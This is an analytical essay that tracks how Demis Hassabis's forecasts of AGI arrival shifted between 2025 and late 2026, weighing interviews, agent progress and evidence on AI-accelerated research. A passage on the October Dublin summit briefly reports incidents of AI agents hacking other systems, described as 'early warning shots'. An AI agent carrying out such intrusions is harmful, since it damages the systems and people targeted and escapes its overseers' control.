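On 20 May Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis again, on stage at Google's developer conference, I/O. Google co-founder Sergey Brin joined them unannounced. Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, Hassabis said "Just after", and Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", VentureBeat reported. Hassabis replied that Brin only had to call for AGI, whereas he had to deliver it, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025).

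The exchange was light-hearted, but it is useful evidence of what Hassabis meant by "five to ten years". He was asked only for "before" or "after", and he chose to add "just". He would have had less reason to add it if he thought the middle of the range, 2032 or 2033, was most likely. His answer fits better with a most likely date of about 2030 or 2031, plus a few years to allow for delays. However, the 2030 date came from the question, and he may not have wanted to seem far apart from one of Google's founders.

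Shortly afterwards, Roose and his co-host, Casey Newton, asked Hassabis why he and Brin disagreed when both could see the same research. Hassabis said there wasn't much difference between just before 2030 and just after. He added that "my timeline's been pretty consistent since the start of DeepMind in 2010", and that AGI should arrive around the end of the 20 years. But he also said he put most of the probability between five and ten years away.

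These answers are compatible if his probability distribution is lopsided. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave 25 percent to the years before May 2030, 20 percent to the following 12 months, 35 percent to the next four years and 20 percent to everything later. Then the five-to-ten-year window holds 55 percent of the probability, and the most likely single year begins in May 2030, but the median falls around the end of 2031. With a distribution like this, he could honestly say both "just after 2030" and "five to ten years" in the same week.

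He said he was unsure of the date because it is hard to predict anything precisely that far ahead and nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AGI will need. He also said the date depends on the definition of AGI. In his view, a machine that could do what a typical person can do would be a big economic milestone, but he wouldn't call it AGI.

In the Wired interview published in June, Hassabis said that DeepMind was "pretty much dead on track" and that there was "maybe a 50 percent chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. Fifty percent is slightly less than "most" of the probability, but the difference is too small to count as a change of mind. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) mentioned the range but left out the percentage.

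In the same Wired interview, Hassabis said that if everything went well, people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, and "I think that will begin to happen in 2030". That date makes little sense if AGI, which was supposed to make this possible, was more likely to arrive in 2033. In April he had told Perrigo that much the same future was ten years or more away, so he was probably not choosing his dates very carefully.

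Google released its Gemini 3 model in November, and Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away. Taken literally, the window had moved to late 2030 to late 2035. His dated forecasts for the three years were:

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | About 2026 to 2033 |
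| February 2024 | Interview with Patel | "AGI-like systems within the next decade" | By early 2034 |
| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| February 2025 | Paris | "perhaps 5 years or something away" | About early 2030 |
| March 2025 | London briefing | Five to ten years (reported) | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2025 | Interview with Perrigo | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030 to 2035 |
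| May 2025 | Google I/O | "Just after" 2030 | About 2031 |
| June 2025 | Wired interview | "maybe a 50 percent chance" in five to ten years | Median between 2030 and 2035 |
| November 2025 | After the release of Gemini 3 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |

### Why the forecast got longer

Hassabis's forecasts did not get steadily shorter. He gave the one with the earliest predicted date in January 2025. Eight weeks later, in mid-March, the middle of his window had moved more than three and a half years later, from early 2029 to the autumn of 2032. He doesn't seem to have explained the change. On Hard Fork, where he had an obvious opportunity to do so, he described his timeline as consistent and didn't mention the January figure.

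A change of definition can't be the reason, since he gave Kantrowitz his usual definition in January and repeated it in almost the same words in London in March.

The main surprise of those weeks was a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Hassabis played down. In NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*, he said that it contained "no actual new scientific advance". He was also becoming slightly more optimistic about the breakthroughs still to come. In December he had thought two or three were needed. By May he thought the number was "a couple", in Axios' paraphrase, and that the industry might already have part of one in models that reason before they answer.

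He may have become more careful about what he promised, since a chief executive who names 2028 and misses it looks worse than one who names 2035 and is early. The only other evidence for this is Brin's joke about sandbagging, which suggests that at least one colleague suspected it. But someone set on caution would have been unlikely to say "just after" 2030 to an audience of developers.

The wording of the questions is a better explanation. Kantrowitz had suggested "a couple years", and Hassabis corrected him upwards. Perrigo had only asked what kept him up at night, and Hassabis brought up five to ten years himself. A number that someone volunteers is more likely to be their settled view than one they give to correct an interviewer. The January window also meets the later one at 2030, so he could have had that year in mind both times and only changed whether he talked about the years before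 it or after it.

Even so, the two forecasts aren't quite consistent. "Probably three to five years" implies a more than 50% chance of AGI before early 2030, while putting "most" of the probability between five and ten years implies a less than 50% chance by then. Unless he changed his mind that spring, at least one forecast was less precise than it sounded, most likely the January one, since he never repeated it in the interviews that followed.

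## January to May 2026: "2030, plus or minus a year"

In January 2026 Hassabis again said AGI was five to ten years away. By the third week of May he was forecasting 2030, plus or minus a year. He had stopped mentioning the mid-2030s, but his forecasts already included 2030 in January.

### Davos and New Delhi

In January Hassabis spoke alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, recalled that a year earlier Hassabis had given a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by that. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Later in the session he mentioned "my timelines of like five to 10 years away".

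Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave the 50 percent figure on that stage, but Minton Beddoes supplied the number and Hassabis accepted it. He probably did hold that view. In a Bloomberg interview the same week, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

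Five to ten years from January 2026 is January 2031 to January 2036, but a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before that range begins. "Five to ten years" therefore makes more sense as a cautious way of saying "about five years, and possibly much longer" than as a neutral summary of when he expected AGI. That reading also fits his May 2025 estimate of "just after" 2030.

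That week, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Kahn reported. He also warned Kantrowitz that companies should not use AGI as a marketing term, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He thought the industry was running into limits on how quickly it could accelerate. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, listed two: a shortage of the fast memory chips that AI processors need and a retreat from open research.

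Amodei, by contrast, thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. He said they disagreed because they had different views on how soon AI could speed up its own development. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, and he thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. Those models would help build better models, which would help build better ones, and so on.

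Hassabis agreed that this could work for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But he expected science and robotics to slow the process down, because a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it, and a robot has to move in real time. He said that closing the loop in some fields might require AGI. If so, the loop can't produce AGI on its own. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years.

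A month later, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Hassabis gave a shorter range. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quoted him on 18 February as saying that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", or early 2031 to early 2034. Panda also wrote that Hassabis had suggested AGI could arrive by the end of the decade, although the quoted range begins just after that. On 19 February, Hassabis told the same summit that AGI was approaching "maybe within the next five years", according to Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*.

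Taken literally, Hassabis's remarks moved his estimate from "no earlier than February 2031" to "no later than February 2031" in a day or two. He is unlikely to have learned anything in that time that justified the change. Both times he spoke of a "threshold moment", so he was probably repeating a prepared line without paying much attention to the number. A difference of two or three years between two of his remarks may therefore mean very little.

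### April

In 20VC's podcast *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), released on 7 April, Hassabis said that he had a probability distribution for the date, with "a very good chance of it being within the next five years", or by April 2031. That sounds like more than the even odds he had given in January for a date only a few months earlier than April 2031.

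Hassabis said in the same interview that his view hadn't really changed, so The Decoder described the five-year assessment as unchanged since 2010. Only the predicted arrival date could have stayed the same, because "within five years" would have meant 2015 when DeepMind began.

Later that month he took part in a San Francisco conference, mainly about AI agents, held by the investment firm Sequoia. He also gave an interview to Garry Tan of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. The interview, *How to Build the Future* (2026), appeared on 29 April. Speaking of AGI timelines, Hassabis said "mine's like 2030 or something like this", according to a transcript. He was advising founders who wanted to work on difficult technologies such as new materials or medicines, and said that anyone starting such a company now should expect AGI to appear midway through the work.

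### The statements of May

The May forecasts are easy to confuse, because Hassabis made them within about a week and Axios had a part in two of them.

On Tuesday 19 May, at the opening keynote of Google's developer conference, I/O, he began by saying that AGI was just a few years away. He ended the show by predicting that people would look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". He didn't name a year. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* quoted the line as "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which changes a prediction about how people would look back into a statement about the present. He later explained at Stanford that he was imagining the view from about ten years on.

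The next day he gave the forecast of "around 2030, plus or minus a year" in an onstage interview with Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios. PCMag reported that he also expected AGI to arrive through gradual upgrades rather than one abrupt disruption. A gradual arrival would make the one-year margin harder to check. If the upgrades stretch from 2029 to 2032, two people who accept his definition could still disagree by more than a year about when a system first met it.

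He again named 2030, "either plus or minus a year", in an interview with Harry McCracken the same week, published in Fast Company Middle East as *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026). The subheading shortened this to "by 2030". In the Stanford conversation, also that week, he gave the same year and margin, preceded by "maybe".

On 26 May, Axios published a separate interview with Hassabis by the reporter Ina Fried, which is the source of the paraphrase about 2029. Axios also wrote that he predicted AGI could arrive "in four years — or even sooner". Sherwood News drew its 2029–30 window from this interview, with "3 to 4 years away" in the headline, although Hassabis had included 2031 every time he stated the margin himself.

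He may have told Fried that he leaned towards the early side. He did move that way later in the year, when *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. For May, though, three statements in his own words should count for more than one paraphrase, and all three give 2029 to 2031.

| Date (2026) | Occasion | What he said | Implied arrival date |
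|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos, with Amodei | "five to 10 years away" | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
| January | Bloomberg interview | 50 percent chance by 2030 (reported) | Median about 2030 |
| February | India summit | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | Early 2031 to early 2034 |
| 19 February | India summit | "maybe within the next five years" | By early 2031 |
| 7 April | 20VC podcast | "a very good chance" within five years | Probably by April 2031 |
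| 29 April | Y Combinator interview | "like 2030 or something like this" | About 2030 |
| 19 May | I/O keynote | "just a few years away" | No clear date |
| 20 May | Onstage with Allen | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| Same week | Fast Company profile | 2030, "either plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| Same week | Stanford | "maybe" 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
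| 26 May | Axios interview | Around 2030, with 2029 possible (reported) | About 2030 |

The January odds and the May margin imply different chances of AGI by the end of 2031. In January, Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. If the other 50 percent is spread evenly over the five years from 2031 to 2035, the chance by the end of 2031 is 60 percent. On the readings discussed earlier, the May margin raises that chance to between 75 and 95 percent. The median moved about six months earlier, from the end of 2030 to the middle of that year. On these assumptions, the main change was that Hassabis became more confident that AGI would not arrive after 2031.

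### His reasons

At Stanford, university president Jonathan Levin asked Hassabis what he had meant by "the foothills of the singularity." Hassabis mentioned agents and several technologies that had come together early. He gave these as reasons for using the phrase, but they also bear on his date for AGI. He gave more reasons in the Axios interview.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. A language model receives a goal, chooses an action, such as running a program, and uses the result to choose the next action. This loop repeats until the task is done. At the Sequoia conference, Sonya Huang, a partner at the firm, said that models, tools and harnesses, the three ingredients of agents, had finally come together, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). A harness is the software around the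 model that runs the loop.

Hassabis told Levin that agents had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" this year, though it was still early days. Progress on agents matters to his forecast because AGI, as he defines it, has to plan and act as well as answer questions. "Agents are that path," he told Tan. In January he had told Bloomberg that agents were held back because a system that is good at 95 percent of a task is no use to someone who wants to hand over the whole task.

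Some simple arithmetic shows why agents can become useful quite suddenly. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, then

chance of finishing a task of n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore be enough for people to start using an agent at work. But an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step would finish a 200-step task only 13 percent of the time, so success at office tasks doesn't imply success at projects that take months.

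Hassabis also had a product to promote. Google announced its own agent, Gemini Spark, at I/O, and he told McCracken that he wouldn't recommend the best-known rival, OpenClaw, "for any real work" because it was so insecure. But he had made similar points about agents to Tan three weeks earlier, and other companies were building many of the agents people found useful.

He also told Levin that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had already arrived and were coming together. He didn't list them there, but on 20VC he had said that the field was ahead of his expectations in most areas, citing video-generation models and Genie, a DeepMind system that generates virtual worlds a user can move around in.

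Early arrivals like these make 2030 more likely if AGI needs several parts, since it can't come before the last of them. Suppose it needs four, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being ready by 2030. The chance that all four are ready is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If two arrive early, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 percent. But early arrivals help much less if one of the remaining parts is far harder than the rest, because that part will determine the date. Hassabis still thought some hard parts were missing, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and good video models don't make that ability easier to build.

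Axios also attributed his forecast to "growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path". Those are the reporter's words, but Hassabis had told Tan much the same. He was pretty sure that today's main methods would be part of the final design, and he couldn't imagine researchers realising in a couple of years that they had reached a dead end.

The risk that the current approach is a dead end limits how confident a forecaster can be. If Hassabis gave a 20 percent chance that the whole approach was wrong, and starting again would delay AGI until the 2040s, he could be at most 80 percent sure of AGI by 2031, however fast current systems improved. Lowering that risk to 5 percent would raise the limit to 95 percent without changing the year he thinks most likely, which would explain why he dropped the later years from his forecast.

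His confidence may not have grown much between January and May. In December 2024 he had expected AGI to need two or three more big breakthroughs. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg that it might need one or two, or perhaps "a small handful, less than five", and gave a 50 percent chance that transformers alone would be enough. In April he told Tan that there was about a 50-50 chance that any big ideas were missing, and that he didn't think there were more than one or two. His maximum had fallen since January, but he had already given even odds then.

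Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the field is on the wrong path. He argued at Davos that language models have succeeded because "language is easy", and that they will never reach human-level intelligence. They can pass a bar exam, but nobody has a household robot. He said he couldn't imagine building agents that couldn't predict the consequences of their actions, and he thinks such prediction requires a "world model" learned from something richer than text, such as video.

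The useful agents of 2026 are some evidence against LeCun, since most of them run on language models. He could reply that robots are the real test, because these agents work mainly with code and documents, where the model has seen millions of examples and mistakes are easy to undo. Hassabis partly agrees with LeCun. He thinks world models may be needed and has worked on Genie, but he expects researchers to build them on top of today's models, whereas LeCun wants to start from something else. Kahn's article described both men as saying that language models "are not a path to human-level intelligence", which overstates Hassabis's view. A month later in New Delhi, Hassabis called models like Gemini "a critical part of the ultimate AGI solution".

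He also told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". He distinguished this from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems significantly speed up the development of their own successors. He said all the leading laboratories were focused on recursive self-improvement, which would bring clear gains in research speed as well as risks.

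The distinction greatly affects the date. Suppose four years of research remain at the current pace, and writing code takes up a quarter of that time. Agents that halve the coding time save six months, and even agents that write all the code instantly save only a year. With recursive self-improvement, the savings compound. If the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the development time of the next by a fifth, five generations take about 40 months instead of 60.

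In May, Hassabis described an early version of the process that Amodei had relied on in January, but he didn't assume that the rest of it would follow. His 2030 estimate doesn't seem to depend on full recursive self-improvement, since in January he had given even odds for that year while calling the closing of the loop "an unknown". If the loop did close, AGI could come earlier.

Competition between companies probably matters too, though he would have preferred to do without it. He told Levin that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best researchers checking each step. AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later", according to McDowell's transcript. If so, the commercial race brought the date forward from about 2040. This complicates his claim that DeepMind's 20-year plan is on schedule, because either in 2010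 the founders expected a race, or the careful research project he wanted would have finished a decade late.

### Why he said "singularity"

In his Bloomberg interview in January, Hassabis dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity as "very premature". Four months later, he used the word "singularity" himself when he closed Google's biggest event of the year. He told Semafor that the choice was deliberate. "We debated it back and forth," he said, and added that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

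The two statements are easier to reconcile once it's clear what Hassabis means by "singularity". Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, introduced the recording of the Davos session by describing the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI systems can improve themselves faster than humans can understand or control. Hassabis wasn't predicting that for 2026, since he told Axios he saw only soft self-improvement so far. He uses the word for the era around the arrival of AGI, and "foothills" for its beginnings, with a lot of work still to do. But few people watching a keynote would have known he had his own definition, and TechYes (2026) took the line to mean that "we've possibly arrived at" the foothills.

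He admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare, and he complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AI seriously enough. He expects AGI to have 10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, over a decade instead of a century. He also said it was "a good moment to kind of strike while the iron is hot", since the government in Washington was considering an order to require tests of new models before release.

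Hassabis seems not to have chosen 2030 only to make people hurry, although that would be a reason to name an early date. He had given the same year to Tan's audience of start-up founders in April, and in January, when he was playing down the singularity, he had told Bloomberg it had even odds. He had also used his longer range to urge haste. At Davos he argued that economists should start work now, because even five to ten years "isn't a lot of time". If he had simply wanted to alarm people, he could have moved closer to Amodei's one to two years.

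His aim is more likely to have affected which part of the forecast he emphasised. A government preparing for AGI should care about the earliest plausible date, just as people who build flood defences plan for a bad year rather than an average one. Telling Axios that AGI might come in 2029 would suit his aim even if he thought 2031 just as likely. This is another reason not to treat the 2029 remark as a new forecast. There is less reason to doubt the 2030 estimate, because he had given it before he set out to provoke anyone.

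## June to December 2026: from around 2030 to two or three years

In October 2026 Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. In May he had estimated 2030, plus or minus a year. AGI could still arrive in 2030 or 2031, as that estimate allowed, but Hassabis now seems to expect it sooner. Between the two forecasts he repeatedly described AGI as close, mostly without naming a year.

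### June and July

In June, Reed Albergotti of Semafor interviewed Hassabis on stage at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival in France. The AI Corner's newsletter article about the interview, *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, has a forecast in its headline but no quotation to support it. *Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) gives no date for AGI, and neither does Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent*.

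The newsletter doesn't quote Hassabis giving a date for AGI. The closest quotation is about risks. He called AI-assisted hacking a warning shot and said that biological, nuclear and other risks would follow, "maybe in the next couple of years". The newsletter's range of two to five years, counted from June 2026, runs from mid-2028 to mid-2031 and overlaps with most of his May window. The writer may have worked it out from Hassabis's earlier statements, so it shouldn't count as a new forecast.

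In July, Hassabis published an essay on regulation, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, as he had told his Stanford audience in May he probably would. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", adding "probably" and "short" to the "just a few years away" he had said on stage in May. The phrase gives no year, so we can't tell from it whether his estimate had changed.

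He had a practical reason to publish then. The US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-vetted partners until officials had tested it.

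Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. It would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, companies would volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Amodei wanted a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

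Hassabis wrote that the proposed body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. At Stanford he had guessed that a more careful, collaborative approach would have delayed AGI by perhaps ten years. His forecasts therefore seem to assume that the race continues. If governments adopted the strongest version of his proposal, AGI could arrive later than he predicts even if he has judged the technology correctly.

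### A new job

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In notes to staff, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI, and Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini and frontier research as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

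Giving up the running of a laboratory because you think AGI is near is better evidence of that belief than saying so in interviews, since it involves a sacrifice. Hassabis may not have given up much, though. Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was in effect already running DeepMind day to day.

Setbacks also gave Google reasons to reorganise. Nolan reported that its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind a planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by as much as 7 percent on the first trading day after those two departures. Hassabis said at Cannes that DeepMind still had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory. Pichai's August note was also upbeat,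 though he mentioned "the areas where we need to improve".

The new job may have made it easier for Hassabis to name an early date. He had joked to Brin in May 2025 that he was the one who had to deliver AGI. From August 2026, delivering it was mainly Kavukcuoglu's responsibility. The change of job can't fully explain the October forecast, since Hassabis had told Kantrowitz "three to five years" in January 2025, while he was still chief executive.

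Also in August, in an interview with the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, he reportedly put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50 percent, the same odds he had given in January. "By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, so his median date was either the end of 2029, only a couple of months after the latest date he would give in October, or the end of 2030.

### The October forecast

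On 14 October Hassabis told an AI summit in Dublin that incidents in which AI agents had hacked other systems were "early warning shots", and that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security didn't improve, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought current systems weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage. This forecast was about hacking, but it fits an AGI date of 2028 or 2029, since he would presumably expect serious attacks to become possible before AGI.

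About a week later The Wall Street Journal published Ben Cohen's interview with Hassabis. The Journal's magazine had named him its technology innovator of the year, so the piece was more a profile of a prizewinner than a close examination of his timeline. Kanchwala quoted him as saying "It's soon". Several other outlets gave the figure of two to three years as a paraphrase. They were all summarising the same interview, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

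His next remark is more informative, though its wording varies with the translation. In *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), he says that he is updating his expected timeline closer and closer. In InternetUA's Ukrainian version, *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he says that his forecasts are getting closer and closer to the present.

The Ukrainian wording could fit an unchanged forecast, since AGI expected in 2030 would still get a year closer every year. The Chinese wording uses the verb "updating", which suggests that Hassabis was revising the date. The numbers support this second reading. On 20 May the middle of his window, mid-2030, was 4.1 years away. Five months later it was 3.7 years away, but the middle of "two to three years" is 2.5. The passing of time explains less than half a year of the change, and the other 14 months or so come from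 an earlier predicted date.

Both outlets gave his earlier forecast as "three to five years", which is a fair conversion of the May estimate because 2029 to 2031 is three to five years after 2026. But 澎湃新闻 also wrote that he had told Stanford "three to five years" in June, with an error of no more than one year. The talk took place in May, though McDowell published the transcript in June, and Hassabis gave the year 2030 with a margin of one year. The "three to five years" already includes that margin, so adding another year at each end would widen the window to between two and six years. A reader of this version would think that the new forecast fell entirely inside the old one, but the two overlap only from January to October 2029.

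| Date (2026) | Occasion | What he said | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Interview at Cannes | Two to five years (newsletter headline only) | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| July | Essay on regulation | "probably only a few short years away" | No clear date |
| 5 August | Note to staff | "close at hand" | No clear date |
| August | Interview with Hall | About 50 percent by 2030 (reported) | Median at the end of 2029 or 2030 |
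| October | Wall Street Journal interview | Two to three years (reported) | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis doesn't seem to have given a different date in November or early December.

His remark to the Journal is also hard to reconcile with his claim on 20VC in April that his view hadn't really changed. He may have counted only large changes in April, or the revisions he mentioned in October may all have been recent. Either way, he has now said that the date is moving, so October's forecast is better evidence of a change than Axios' paraphrase about 2029 was in May.

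### What could have changed his mind

The accounts of the interview offer little explanation for the new forecast. 澎湃新闻 wrote that Hassabis based it partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, but the evidence it listed doesn't explain the change well. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May. In a February report, it had claimed that its drug-design system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. It also planned to apply for its first clinical trial by the end of the year.

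Hassabis must have known about the February results when he gave his May forecast, so they can't explain why he changed it afterwards. They also concern a specialised system, which could become ten times more accurate at predicting how a molecule fits into a protein without getting any better at planning a project or learning a new job. The connection to AGI may be the newspaper's own, since nobody quoted makes it. Hassabis did say he saw hard things ahead but no insurmountable obstacles, though he was apparently talking about the benefits of AI for health.

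He doesn't seem to have weakened his definition of AGI. 澎湃新闻 gave his usual one. InternetUA first described AGI as able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level, which is a weaker definition, but later in the same article wrote that he particularly stressed the word "general".

He had more relevant evidence than came up in the interview. In May, Gemini 4 was still unreleased. By August he was telling staff about "great progress" on it, and in October Google reported that one version, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend of earlier models. Other companies' models had also improved quickly, and AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Someone who had expected these results in 2027 could reasonably make their AGI estimate a year earlier. However, Gemini 3.5 Pro had been late, though a delay at one company is weaker evidence about the field than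 about that company.

Faster research is another possible reason. In October, mid-2030 was 3.7 years away. For the same amount of progress to take 2.5 years, research would have to go about one and a half times as fast as he had assumed in May. If it went twice as fast, AGI would arrive in the late summer of 2028, slightly before his new window opens. So he could have reached the new forecast by expecting a substantial and lasting increase in the speed of research, without expecting an explosion.

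### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google's own evidence from that month doesn't show such an increase. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to the work. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

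The 88 percent figure only counts the changes that involved a person and doesn't measure how long that person spent on them, so AI could have been helping a lot even though the figure is high. Suppose all changes used to take the same amount of work, people now spend no time on 12 percent of them, and AI halves the time they spend on the rest. Total human time falls to 44 percent of what it was, so programming goes 2.3 times as fast.

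Even that wouldn't speed up the whole of research very much. If a share f of research time goes on work that AI makes s times as fast, and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If programming takes a quarter of research time and s is 2.3, research as a whole goes only about 16 percent faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. A 16 percent speedup would be hard to detect in a capability index, particularly if improvements were also getting harder to find. Google's engineers could therefore rely on AI all day without visibly accelerating the company's progress.

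Kavukcuoglu later gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if he was using the term loosely to include engineers working faster with AI, which Hassabis had called only "soft self-improvement". AI could also be a major cause of Google's progress without speeding it up, if that progress would otherwise have slowed.

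Google may also have begun to benefit more in the few weeks between the two statements, but that is a short time for such a change. Kavukcuoglu was speaking as the new head of a laboratory that had been releasing models rapidly, and a company can speed up its releases by making each improvement smaller. For the period up to October, Google's measurements are better evidence than his description.

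The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a competitor, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

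By the formula above, making programming instantaneous would double the speed of research only if programming had taken up at least half of the time. If it had taken up a quarter, research could speed up by at most a third. So if AI help accounts for most of a doubling, either programming took up far more than a quarter of the work at Anthropic, or AI was also helping to choose, run and interpret experiments.

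METR's estimate has two limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate too, so outsiders can't check the central part of the argument. METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and let a grader tell whether the model has succeeded. Those are also the easiest tasks to train a model on, so progress on them could double while progress on judgement or long-term planning barely changed.

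Google's findings and METR's cover different companies and use different measures, so both could be right. Anthropic may have gained more because it concentrated earlier on models that write code, or its measure may be more sensitive to the things AI has improved. But if access to good coding models were enough to double the pace of research, Google should have seen some of the effect too. Together, the two results make it likely that AI is speeding up some AI research, but doubtful that the whole field is moving twice as fast.

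METR published its estimate on 5 November, after the Journal interview, so Hassabis can't have been relying on it, though he may have heard similar things from other researchers. Some of his former colleagues were already pursuing the idea. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, left to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Alphabet as a founding investor. His move shows that experienced researchers thought automation was worth attempting, but it isn't evidence that automation was already working.

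Hassabis had also doubted that this kind of acceleration could produce AGI by itself. The Chinese account of the Cannes interview, AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), reported that he didn't think models could reach AGI by improving themselves through code and text alone. In the milder words quoted in The AI Corner, he said that a full AGI system would also have to understand the physical world. That requirement applies to the finished system and leaves open how researchers build it. Faster programming could help them build better video models or robot simulators.

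In his July essay, he listed "recursively self-improving systems" among the future developments that would need strong safeguards, so he expected them but did not yet describe them as the current state of research. The most likely explanation for his October forecast is that he saw models improve faster than he had expected and thought AI would help more with the remaining work. If he was counting on that help, he was relying on a speed-up that his own laboratory had not yet been able to measure.

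## What Hassabis says AGI must do, and what he says is missing

Hassabis's forecasts changed considerably between January 2025 and October 2026, but his definition of AGI hardly did. In January 2025 he defined it to Kantrowitz as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He used nearly the same words in Bangalore in February 2026, when he said the definition had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. In October 2026 Kanchwala paraphrased it as the full range of human cognitive abilities. These sources support his claim only for the 21 months they cover.

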